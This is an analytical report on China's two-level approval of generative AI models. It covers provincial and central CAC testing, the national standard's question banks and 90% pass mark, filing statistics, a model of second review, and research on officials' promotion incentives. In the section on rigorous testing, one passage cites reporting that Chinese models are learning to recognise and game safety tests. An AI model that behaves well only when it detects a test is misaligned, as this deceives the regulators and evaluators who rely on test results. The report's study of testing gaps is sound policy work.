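# Local and National Review of AI Models in China and How Strictly They Are Tested

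## How generative AI services are tested and approved in China

A company in China that wants to offer the public a chatbot or image generator it has built needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC's office in the company's home province or province-level city, such as Shanghai, first checks the paperwork and tries out the model. If this office (the "provincial CAC") is satisfied, it passes the application to the national office in Beijing (the "central CAC"), which reviews the case again and decides.

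The first officials to examine a model work where its developer employs people and pays taxes. That may make them lenient or nervous, and the central review may or may not correct the result. Very few outsiders have seen a test, and the CAC publishes approvals but not refusals. Most of what researchers know about how such officials behave comes from pollution control, food safety and industrial policy, which Chinese local governments have handled for longer. The approval procedure is easier to describe, although sources disagree about it too.

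### What the law requires

The legal basis is the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 with the agreement of six other ministries and agencies. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in China. They do not apply to a company or university that builds a model but does not offer it to the public.

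Article 17 of the Interim Measures also requires the provider of any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file its algorithm under an earlier regulation. In an early analysis for the law firm Han Kun, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, Xie and Zhao (2023) called these duties the core regulatory requirements for generative AI. Article 17 does not mention a provincial test, a central review or permission to launch.

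Three procedures now exist, with confusingly similar names.

The oldest procedure is the algorithm filing (算法备案). It comes from the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), a regulation on recommendation algorithms in force since 1 March 2022. A provider can launch its service first, then has ten working days to enter its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a few other particulars in an online system. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this procedure as relatively easy and largely a formality. The article draws on official documents and on interviews, held between April and June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

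The second procedure is the model filing (大模型备案), called "filing" from here on. It applies to developers that offer their own generative model to the public and is the one with two levels of review. It developed through practice after the Interim Measures appeared. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one of the lawyers told Bit Wise.

Registration (登记) is the newest and least demanding procedure. It covers applications that use someone else's filed model, typically through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). A travel company whose booking assistant uses another company's filed model, for example, would need a registration but not a filing. The local CAC handles registration, and the company does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

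Developers can use a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), for the assessment that a filing requires. The standard has been in force since 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, the model and its safeguards, including the scores a model must reach, and has an appendix of assessment methods.

### One application from start to finish

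The clearest official account of the filing is *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the industry and information technology bureau of Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province. It breaks the process into six steps.

A Guangzhou company with a new chatbot, for example, first reports to the Guangdong provincial CAC and receives the filing form. Second, it prepares its documents, using the form and a list of assessment points. Third, it assesses the model internally, writes up the results and sets up accounts through which officials can test the chatbot. Fourth, it submits all this to the provincial CAC.

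In its application, the company describes what the service does, how the algorithm works, what data went into training and how it moderates content. It attaches the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules it gave to the people who labelled its data, the list of keywords it blocks and the questions it used to test the model. The provincial CAC can therefore see the company's test questions before it sets its own.

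The bureau asks for two kinds of test account, one with the company's added moderation policy switched on and one without it. Many chatbots have a separate filter around the model, which screens what users type and what the model answers. On the filtered account, the tester sees roughly what the public would see, while on the other the tester sees how the model itself behaves. Some models behave well only because a keyword list catches their bad answers, and a user who rephrases the question may get past the list. The bureau gives no reason for asking for both kinds of account, but having both seems clearly useful, because a tester with only the filtered one could easily miss this weakness.

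In step five, the provincial CAC checks the documents and runs what the bureau calls a "technical test (safety test)". If the application passes, the provincial CAC sends it to the central CAC. If it fails, the company gets feedback, corrects its documents or adjusts the model, and submits again. The bureau doesn't mention a limit on attempts.

In the sixth step, the central CAC re-examines the documents and carries out a "technical review" (技术评审). A company that passes receives a filing number and a place on the CAC's public list. One that fails must file again, which seems to mean returning to the provincial CAC. Failing at this stage therefore sets a developer back much more than failing earlier.

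The bureau describes the provincial step as a *test* (测试) and the central step as a *review* (评审). The guide does not specify whether central staff put new questions to the model during the review or whether experts only read the province's results. If they only read the results, the central review could miss the same problems as a weak provincial test, because nobody in Beijing would have seen the model's answers to questions the province did not ask.

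Bit Wise's interviews are consistent with companies making repeated attempts. A company may have to retrain its model several times before the CAC is satisfied with the model's behaviour, and one lawyer said that a company cannot really "fail" because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have been refused or delayed.

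It is also impossible to calculate a failure rate from published figures. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the technology news outlet 36Kr, which counted 305 models in China, about 45% of them successfully filed. But academic research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to put them online, and the developers of other models may not have applied yet.

On 9 November 2026, after the Guangzhou bureau wrote its guide, the central CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) and blockchain filings, and closed the old algorithm filing system, according to its *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). A company may no longer have to ask its provincial CAC for a form. The announcement covers where companies enter and look up information and does not change who does the testing. Eleven days later, the central CAC was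 still directing providers to their local office for both filing and registration.

### Whether provinces test or only forward papers

Bit Wise's interviewees disagreed about the provincial test, which the Guangzhou account presents as a settled fact. Some said provincial CACs ran their own tests, while others said they only passed documents to the central CAC. Bit Wise suggested that both could be true if practice differs by province, but labelled this as speculation.

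The guide is undated, but it is probably later than those interviews, because the file name of one of its images is a timestamp for 20 January 2025. It supports the account of the first group of interviewees, at least for Guangdong, where the provincial CAC is supposed to test the model and send the application up only if the model passes.

The Guangzhou bureau's account is limited evidence of how provinces test models. It covers only one province, which has a large technology industry, and it comes from an industry bureau rather than the CAC. It is also imprecise on at least one point, since it describes filing and registration as a single process that ends at the central CAC, whereas the central CAC assigns registration to local offices. A written procedure also cannot show how long testers spend with a model or how hard their questions are. A province with few AI developers may well lack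 both the staff and the experience to test a model properly, and might forward the papers after a brief look. Provincial testing now appears to be the official design, but its depth in any given province is unknown.

It is unclear who does the testing. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had handed the tests to outside agencies, but they did not name the agencies, and Bit Wise could not identify them. It is also unclear from the lawyers' account which level of the CAC hires the agencies and who pays them. This is a serious gap for any argument about local incentives. If each province picks and pays its own tester, the tester has reason to consider what the province wants, whereas results should vary less between provinces if a few national laboratories serve many of them.

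Bit Wise found no official information on what the tests cover. Everyone interviewed expected the top priority to be "content security", which in China mainly means preventing politically unacceptable output. The Interim Measures require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values".

### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether this process is closer to registration or licensing, and Bit Wise contrasts two of their views. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only have to register their safety assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, writes that regulators came to treat the procedure more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

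Some of the disagreement comes from the word 备案, which English writers translate as "filing", "record-filing" or "registration". In Chinese administrative law, it ordinarily means that a company notifies the authorities rather than asks their permission. But the model filing involves more than notification. The company hands over test accounts before launch, and two levels of the CAC examine the model before a filing number is issued. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can keep a product offline if they dislike what they find. On this evidence, Sheehan describes the model filing more accurately than Zhang. Zhang's description fits the old algorithm filing, as well as registration, which involves only the local office.

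Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, the operator of a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the necessary licences. The operator's notice referred to permits from the industry ministry and to the rules on deep synthesis. The removal is sometimes mentioned in discussions of how AI services are approved, but it shows how cautious a distributor had become and has little bearing on the CAC's own procedure.

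Unlike an ordinary licence, the filing lacks a stable written procedure. Bit Wise's sources agreed that the rules were poorly formalised and kept changing, so experiences could vary between companies and over as little as three months. The sources gave conflicting accounts of whether companies start the process themselves or wait for the CAC to call them in. The Guangzhou guide and the national standard have since filled some of this gap, but much still depends on the judgement of the officials involved, and therefore on whom they have to please.

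### Whom a provincial CAC answers to

Under China's system of dual leadership, a local agency answers both to the government or Party committee of its own area and to the same agency one level up. The Guangdong CAC therefore answers to the leadership of Guangdong and to the central CAC in Beijing. The CAC system also combines Party and state. The central CAC's website carries the names of both a state agency and the office of a Party commission on cybersecurity. Provincial CACs generally have the same dual identity, with the provincial Party committee above them.

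The central CAC writes the rules, assigns national tasks and decides every filing, but the province controls the pay and most of the careers of staff in the provincial office. As is usual in Chinese administration, the provincial Party committee appoints the head of the office, and salaries come from the provincial budget. The central CAC can return an application or criticise a provincial office, and it may have a voice in senior appointments. The filing rules do not cover staffing, and details may vary by province.

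The provincial leaders who appoint the officials testing a Guangzhou chatbot would also like the company to do well. Other parts of local government openly help applicants. Guangzhou's industry bureau wrote the guide to getting through the process, and some local governments pay companies a reward when a filing succeeds. Testers can therefore face pressure to approve models from the people who appoint and pay them, though this does not show that they are lenient. Pressure to be careful comes mainly from Beijing, or from fear of the local consequences if an approved model causes a scandal.

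### How many services have passed

The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November 2026, gives the latest national count. By 31 October, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed a registration. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions from the totals gives the figures for the end of 2024.

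| Date | Filings, total | Registrations, total |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have been growing faster than filings. In September and October 2026, local CACs completed 224 registrations, while there were 133 new filings. Well over half of the approvals in those two months therefore came from a local office, with no central review. The underlying models had already passed both local and central review, which removes much of the risk. But a company that builds an application on a filed model can add its own instructions, documents and users, and only the local CAC reviews the combination.

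The central CAC completed 133 filings in 61 days, more than two a day including weekends and holidays, and it must also have spent time on applications that it turned back. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when the total number of filings was below 200, that the CAC was already struggling with the volume and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August of that year the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and to lower companies' compliance costs. The number of central reviewers is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the hours spent per model, but the pace makes it unlikely that Beijing repeats a thorough provincial test from scratch each time, unless it has automated most of the work.

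### New duties for provincial offices in 2026

Provincial CACs took on new duties on 15 July 2026, when rules on human-like AI services came into effect. The CAC and four other agencies had issued the rules on 10 April. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, sets out the provincial offices' new duties.

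Under Article 22, the provider assesses its own service and sends the report to the provincial CAC. It must do this when it launches the service or adds human-like features, when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins, an international law firm, interprets the first condition as requiring the report before launch. The report includes how the service recognises a user in crisis, how long people spend on it and how old they are, which a question-and-answer test of a chatbot would hardly cover.

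The provincial CAC must then review the reports on paper every year and check the facts. If a provider has not assessed its service as required, the office must order a new assessment by a set date, and it may inspect the company on site if it sees a need. App stores must check a human-like service's assessment and filing, and must refuse, flag, suspend or remove a service that breaks the rules. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces an order to stop the service and a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan if people have been harmed.

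Under Article 22, the provincial CAC must share the reports with other departments. No article requires it to send them to the central CAC for a second review, although the central CAC can demand an assessment from a provider. The safety assessment of an AI companion is therefore handled more at the provincial level than a model filing is. However, the new duties do not replace the filing. The 133 filings that the CAC announced for September and October 2026 include one for a human-like service.

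How strictly provinces will review the reports is still unclear. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo (2026) in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* that regulators still had to work out detailed supervision measures and supporting standards. Until they do, each provincial CAC has to decide largely for itself what counts as an adequate assessment and when a doubtful one justifies visiting the company.

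## What counts as strict testing, and what a second reviewer adds

Each provincial CAC has some freedom to decide how closely it examines a model, so comparing provinces requires a definition of strictness. The *rigor* of a test is how likely it is to catch a model that is unsafe by the official standard. A test for politically unacceptable output can therefore be rigorous even if its purpose is censorship. A test can err by approving an unsafe model (a *false pass*) or by holding back a safe one (a *false refusal*).

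### The parts of a rigorous test

A test can only catch the problems it looks for, so its rigor depends on the list of risks. It also depends on the number of questions, because a model may handle ten questions on a subject well and fail the eleventh. Questions become less useful once developers know them, because developers can train a model on them or add their wording to a keyword list. Models have also become better at recognising tests, and *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this is true of Chinese models. Good answers to a familiar-looking test are therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves in everyday use.

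Strictness also depends on how hard the tester tries. A tester who accepts the model's first refusal will find fewer problems than one who rephrases the question, switches language or keeps the conversation going. The pass mark, which sets how many bad answers are allowed, matters too, as does who judges the borderline answers. A tester who depends on the developer, or on a government that wants the developer to succeed, has a reason to judge those answers leniently. A model that passed may also behave differently after an update, so a rigorous system tests again after changes.

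A long review is weak evidence of strict testing, because an application can wait four months in an understaffed office and then get one afternoon of testing. Paperwork is a little more informative, since a description of the training data may reveal a problem, but it does not show how the model answers.

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because it depends on how many of the applications are unsafe. Suppose two offices each receive 100 applications. The first receives 50 unsafe ones and catches 60% of them, so it refuses 30. The second receives 10 unsafe ones and catches 90% of them, so it refuses nine. The first office has a higher refusal rate even though its testing is less strict.

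Outsiders can rarely check directly how strictly a model was tested. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. Only 31 models had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run many more tests privately.

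### What the national standard sets

The national standard for the safety assessment, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), puts numbers on some parts of rigor. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information;
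- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation;
- two risks for sensitive services such as medical advice, namely grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones.

The standard's list of 31 risks has no separate entries for some dangers that worry AI safety researchers. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, told providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and about AI that helps users write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. Neither version includes these among the 31 risks. A tester could ask about weapons under national security, but a test can meet the standard without doing so.

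For the main test, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The tester draws two random samples of at least 1,000 questions each. People grade the answers to one sample, and software grades the answers to the other. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

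A model could pass this test by refusing every question, so the standard adds two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The tester draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

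The 90% mark has a higher status than the bank sizes, the samples and the refusal marks, because it is in the main text and they are in an appendix "for reference". The whole standard is a reference for the authorities, so a province can ask for more or accept less. The 90% mark is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to what the model itself produces, before any separate filter has removed the bad answers.

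| Part of rigor | What the standard sets | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | 31 risks | How much weight each risk gets, and any risk outside the list |
| Questions | Size of the banks, monthly updates | How hard the questions are, and whether officials write their own |
| Effort | Number of questions to draw | Follow-up questions and attempts to get round a refusal |
| Pass mark | 90%, plus the two refusal marks | What counts as a bad answer in borderline cases |
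| Independence | No rule on who tests | Choice of tester |
| Retesting | In-house assessment after important updates | Which updates are important, and whether officials test again |

The 2024 version was more explicit about independence. It let a company assess itself or hire an outside agency, and it required responsible managers to sign an in-house report. Signing makes them answerable for the result, but they still work for the company that wants to launch.

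### How many bad answers a passing model may give

A model can pass even if it gives 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and refuses 15 of the 300 it should answer.

Two provinces can both apply the 90% pass mark and still differ greatly in rigor, because the significance of 100 bad answers out of 1,000 depends on the questions. A 10% failure rate is alarming if the questions are ones anyone might type. If they are designed to provoke bad answers, ordinary users will see such answers much less often than one time in ten.

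A model can also pass on average while failing one subject completely. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answers all 25 badly loses only 2.5 percentage points and can still pass. The refusal test might also miss the problem. If its bank of 500 has the minimum of 20 questions on that risk, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, which is 4% of the sample and within the 5% allowance. Chinese officials are unlikely to approve a chatbot that reliably incites subversion, but the same arithmetic applies to privacy or defamation, where the main bank needs only 20 questions and officials may care less.

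Whoever builds the question bank has a lot of influence over the result. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so the builder can freely choose the other 870 in a bank of 2,000. If the model gets all 870 right because they are easy, it can answer 17% of the required 1,130 badly and still score just over 90% on the whole bank. Chance in which questions are drawn matters much less. A model that fails 12% of the questions in a very large bank has only about a 3% chance of passing on a sample of 1,000.

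The pass marks haven't changed since 2024, but models have improved a good deal, so the marks probably screen out fewer models than before. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud all helped draft the current standard. They know the technology well, but they also have an interest in pass marks their own models can meet.

The standard can still leave some room for the tester's judgement. Agarwal, Morais and Seru found that bank examiners' ratings differed partly because examiners gave different weights to the same issues. Replacing the examiners with a simple algorithm made predictions of bank health worse, but moderate limits on the examiners' discretion could improve the predictions.

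A common set of questions might be one such moderate limit. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities have started building a safety benchmark that addresses problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. If every province had to use it, their results would be easier to compare. It would also be easier for developers to prepare for, unless the questions changed often.

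### What a second review adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) is the classic formal treatment of two-level approval. It compares a hierarchy, in which a lower and then a higher office must approve a project, with a system in which approval from either of two firms is enough. Reviewers in both systems make mistakes. If each office approves a certain project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*², so it lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

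The real numbers for AI models are not public, so this example applies the same reasoning to invented ones. Suppose 100 companies apply and 40 of their models are unsafe. The province misses 30% of the unsafe models and forwards those 12 to the centre. The centre misses 20% of those, so 2.4 unsafe models get approved on average. The table shows what happens when either level does worse.

| Unsafe models the province misses | What the centre does | Unsafe models approved |
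|---|---|---|
| 30% (12 models) | Tests afresh and misses 20% | 2.4 |
| 80% (32 models) | Tests afresh and misses 20% | 6.4 |
| 80% (32 models) | Tests afresh, but is overloaded and misses 30% | 9.6 |
| 30% (12 models) | Repeats the province's questions and catches nothing new | 12 |
| 80% (32 models) | Repeats the province's questions and catches nothing new | 32 |

Even with a very lax province, a good central review cuts the number of unsafe approvals from 32 to 6.4. That is still almost three times the 2.4 approved with the stricter province. To bring that down to 2.4, the centre would have to miss only 7.5% of the unsafe models it sees, instead of 20%.

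The centre would have to manage this with a heavier workload. If the province forwards all 60 safe models, the centre receives 72 applications when the province is strict and 92 when it is lax, an increase of 28%. The additional 20 are all unsafe models that need careful attention and feedback, so the third row assumes a higher miss rate.

The multiplication works only if the centre's 20% is its miss rate for unsafe models that the province missed, which may well be harder to catch than average. Suppose the centre would miss eight of the 40 unsafe models if it tested them all itself, and the province misses the same eight along with some others. Then eight unsafe models get approved whether the province misses 12 or 32, because the centre would have caught every unsafe model that the province catches. A lax province takes up more of the centre's time, but it does not make the public less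 safe unless the centre runs short of time.

A lax province does the most damage when it could have found problems that the centre cannot. That would be true if provincial staff spent days testing a chatbot while central reviewers mostly read the results. The Guangzhou guide does not specify whether the central "technical review" includes new questions, so the real filing could be near the top of the table or near the bottom.

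The drawback of a second review is more false refusals. If each level wrongly holds back 10% of the safe models it reviews, 54 of the 60 safe models reach the centre and 48.6 get approved. The other 11.4 have to wait, make unnecessary changes, or give up.

However, companies can apply again, which reduces false refusals but increases false passes. With the stricter province, an unsafe model has a 6% chance of passing both levels on one attempt. If a company submitted the same model five times and each result were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be about 27%. Companies normally change the model between attempts, which may make it safe or may only remove the answers the tester complained about. Using new questions each time would help testers tell which had happened.

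### When each level relies on the other

So far the two miss rates have been fixed, but real reviewers adjust to each other. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the higher office takes into account that the lower office has already removed some bad projects. In their example with two types of project, both offices become less strict as the share of good projects in the original pool rises. When more than two thirds are good, the offices reject no good projects but accept more bad ones.

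A central reviewer who trusts a province has a similar reason to relax. In the example above, 17% of the applications from the strict province are unsafe, compared with 35% from the lax one, so it is sensible to check the strict province's applications less closely. The danger is that a province becomes lax without the centre noticing, which leaves both levels of review weak at once.

Experiments on double inspection suggest that people do relax in this way, though less than one might fear. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched noisy images for a letter, a task meant to resemble reading mammograms. In one experiment, second inspectors saw scripted, very reliable marks that supposedly came from a first inspector. They spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors.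 In the last part of the experiment, the marks stopped, which left nine letters to find. People working alone found about three of them, while pairs found about six. In a separate experiment, where second inspectors could not see any marks, neither inspector put in less effort than people working alone.

Cymek describes two earlier studies that relate more closely to the worry about AI filings. In one, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague had checked it, but not after an unreliable one. In the other, second inspectors had several tasks to do at once, and their effort dropped substantially. Both findings could apply to the central CAC, which has a heavy caseload and sees each province's record over time. Still, judging a chatbot's answers is very different from spotting a letter, and officials face consequences that paid volunteers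 do not.

The province can rely on the centre as well. If Beijing will catch most mistakes, a thorough provincial test has little effect on the final result, and the province's staff may see little point in it. When both levels test less carefully, two reviews can catch fewer unsafe models than one. A single reviewer who misses 20% of the 40 unsafe models approves eight. Two reviewers who each expect the other to do the work, and who each miss half, together approve ten. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* makes a similar argument about legislation that several bodies can veto. It argues that each body pays attention only some of the time, so occasionally something passes that nobody read closely.

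Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, works out how an organisation can reward careful work at the first stage when it cannot see the effort directly. Ye's model has three ingredients. Careful work raises the chance that the first decision is right by some amount, *D*. Later reviewers preserve a right first decision with probability *S* and repair a wrong one with probability *R*. The organisation can then pay for one of two things:

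- *A correct final decision.* Careful work makes this more likely by *D* × (*S* − *R*).
- *Agreement between the first and final decisions.* Careful work makes this more likely by *D* × (*S* + *R* − 1).

Suppose care raises the province's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the centre preserves 95% of right decisions and corrects 80% of wrong ones. Careful work makes a correct final decision only 3 percentage points more likely, because the centre would have corrected most mistakes anyway. It makes agreement between the province and the centre 15 points more likely. If the centre instead copies whatever the province decides, careful work makes a correct final decision 20 points more likely, but agreement is certain and so can't be used to measure effort. As long as careful work makes both agreement and a correct final decision more likely, agreement is the better measure of effort when the centre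 corrects at least half of the mistakes.

The central CAC could therefore learn something about a province by counting how often it rejects models that the province has passed, but only if its own review is thorough. Otherwise, a low count would mean only that the central CAC had not checked carefully. Unlike Ye's model, the count would also be one-sided, because the central CAC never sees the models that a province holds back. A province could keep a perfect record by refusing every doubtful case.

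### Two research designs

Testing these ideas on real officials is hard because strict and lax offices often deal with different companies. A province may have few AI scandals because its testers are good or because its developers are.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing state and federal examiners who take turns inspecting the same state-chartered American banks. They alternate every 12 or 18 months, regardless of how the bank is doing. Neither group gets the worse banks, so a lasting difference in ratings must come from the examiners. Under identical rules, federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The gap was largest for the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that probably leaves most room for judgement. Testers could easily differ in the same way under a Chinese standard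 that lets them decide how difficult the questions are.

Chinese provinces do not take turns testing the same models. Research on Chinese local government often has to use one of two other designs.

*Difference-in-differences* compares how places change over the same period when only some of them are affected by a new policy. Suppose one province gains the power to approve models without central review, while a neighbouring province does not. Approved chatbots in the first province give 60 bad answers per 1,000 questions before the change and 90 after it. In the neighbouring province, the figure rises from 40 to 50, perhaps because users everywhere have found new tricks. The estimated effect is the first province's rise of 30 minus the neighbour's rise of 10, or 20 bad answers per 1,000 questions. The provinces can start at different levels because the method compares only the rises.

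It does matter whether the first province would also have risen by 10 without the change. Researchers usually check whether the two places moved in parallel in earlier years, which helps but cannot rule out every other explanation. For example, if the province gained the power because its AI industry was booming, a rush of inexperienced developers might have raised the number of bad answers anyway.

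*Regression discontinuity* compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Under the 2026 rules on human-like AI, for example, a service has to assess itself when it reaches 100,000 monthly active users. Services with 98,000 and 102,000 users should be very similar in other ways. If the number of harmful conversations drops suddenly at 100,000 users, the assessment is the likely reason. The cut-off can also be a date, an exam score or a line on a map.

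This design fails if companies can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. A company that wants to avoid the assessment might keep its reported user count at 99,000, so an unusually large number of services just below 100,000 would be a warning sign. Even when the comparison is sound, it applies only to services near the cut-off and would provide little evidence about how an assessment affects a service with 50 million users.

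## Whether promotion depends on growth or on safety

China's Communist Party appoints local leaders, and the level above them decides whom to promote. This gives leaders *promotion incentives*, which are reasons to produce the results their superiors reward. A provincial leader whose superiors reward economic growth may want AI companies to launch their models quickly, and may tell the testers so. The same leader may want strict tests if superiors reward safety instead.

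Promotion incentives and growth targets are different, though easily confused. A *growth target* is a number set for a place, such as 5% GDP growth in the coming year. A leader without a target can still pursue growth to outdo neighbouring areas. Missing a target may not hurt a leader's chances of promotion if superiors care more about something else.

Anti-corruption inspectors can catch a leader who goes easy on a developer in return for money, but when a leader does it to raise growth figures, there is no bribe for them to find.

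Officials' careers can also depend on favours that involve neither growth nor bribes. In *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, Manso (2026) rechecked Chen and Kung's well-known study of land sales. After removing nearly 390,000 apparently duplicate records, Manso still found that companies tied to the families of Politburo members, China's top politicians, paid about 55% less than other buyers for comparable land nearby. The original study also found that provincial Party secretaries who gave such discounts were more likely to be promoted. An AI company with similar family ties might be tested leniently for the same reason, even if growth doesn't help officials' careers.

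### The argument for lenient testing

The worry that promotion incentives weaken AI tests depends on four premises:

1. Superiors promote provincial leaders for economic growth.
2. Approved AI models count as growth.
3. The officials who test models answer to those leaders.
4. The central CAC cannot see how well a province has tested.

If all four premises are true, a provincial leader gains from each approval, can pressure the testers, and runs little risk that Beijing will notice. We should then expect provinces to test leniently. If any premise is false, the argument fails, although provinces might still be lenient for other reasons. The argument also assumes that leaders want growth more than they fear a scandal.

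Approved models plausibly count as growth, since some local governments pay companies for a successful filing. But a city's cash reward does not show that a provincial leader's superiors also count approved models.

The premise about what the central CAC can see is harder to judge. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of Chinese mayors, shows the danger of relying on reports from below. Mayors who reported good results in enforcing the one-child policy were more likely to be promoted, but a measure they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The study attributes this to a government that wanted to reward merit but underestimated how unreliable the reports were. If the central CAC only reads a province's results, it is in much the same position as the officials who relied on the mayors' reports.

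### Whether growth wins promotion

The idea that superiors promote leaders for growth comes from *promotion tournament* theory, in which leaders at the same level compete on measured results, chiefly GDP growth, and the winners move up. The theory became popular as an explanation for China's three decades of very fast growth.

The best-known evidence is *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces did better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. This correlation could arise partly because the Party sends its most promising officials to provinces that are already growing quickly. The data are also more than 30 years old.

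In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) built a database of Central Committee members' biographies and analyzed it with a statistical method designed for ranks that outsiders can only partly observe. They found that strong growth did not bring a higher Party rank at any Party congress of the reform era. Ties to the factions of top leaders mattered a good deal, as did education and the amount of revenue a province collected.

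Connections and growth may also work together. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) studies provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. It counts leaders as connected if they had once worked in the same branch of the Party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the group of seven or nine people that decides which provincial leaders to promote.

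Connected leaders were more likely to be promoted, but mainly when their provinces grew fast. Leaders with weak growth rarely advanced, whatever their connections. An increase in growth of one standard deviation, a measure of how much provinces typically differ, raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. This difference is large, since the average promotion rate was only 7%.

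Jia and colleagues suggest that top politicians want capable colleagues but fear they could become rivals, so they promote strong performers whose loyalty they trust. This fits their finding that growth and connections reinforced each other most when the provincial leader was much younger than the patron. The researchers found no sign that Beijing helped connected leaders boost growth through extra fiscal transfers, state bank loans or special economic zones.

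Below the provinces are prefectures, which usually consist of a city and the surrounding counties, and below those are the counties. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, argue that growth should count for more in promotions at these lower levels. Even a very successful county leader doesn't threaten leaders in Beijing, so the Party can reward results at the lower levels and focus on loyalty at higher ones.

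The results for cities conflict. Landry's *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China* found that in the 1990s a city's economic performance had little effect on whether its mayor was promoted or lost office. *Incentives and Outcomes* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2013) found that in the following decade the top officials of fast-growing cities were significantly more likely to be promoted.

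In *Essays in Chinese political economy* (2020), Wiebe collected new data on prefecture leaders and found no link between growth and promotion. The result was the same with different definitions of promotion, statistical models and measures of growth. Wiebe also found no link among politically connected leaders or among unconnected ones.

In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Wiebe then replicated five papers that had reported a link between growth and promotion for prefecture leaders, and concluded that their results came from data errors or did not survive reasonable changes to the analysis. Wiebe did find some evidence that growth helps county leaders get promoted, as Landry, Lü and Duan would expect.

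A study that finds no link between growth and promotion is less convincing if its growth figures are unreliable. Shen (2022), in *Local Governance in China*, mentions reports that superiors judge a local economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because they distrust its GDP figures. If so, a study based on official GDP could miss a link between real growth and promotion. Wiebe uses several measures of growth, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

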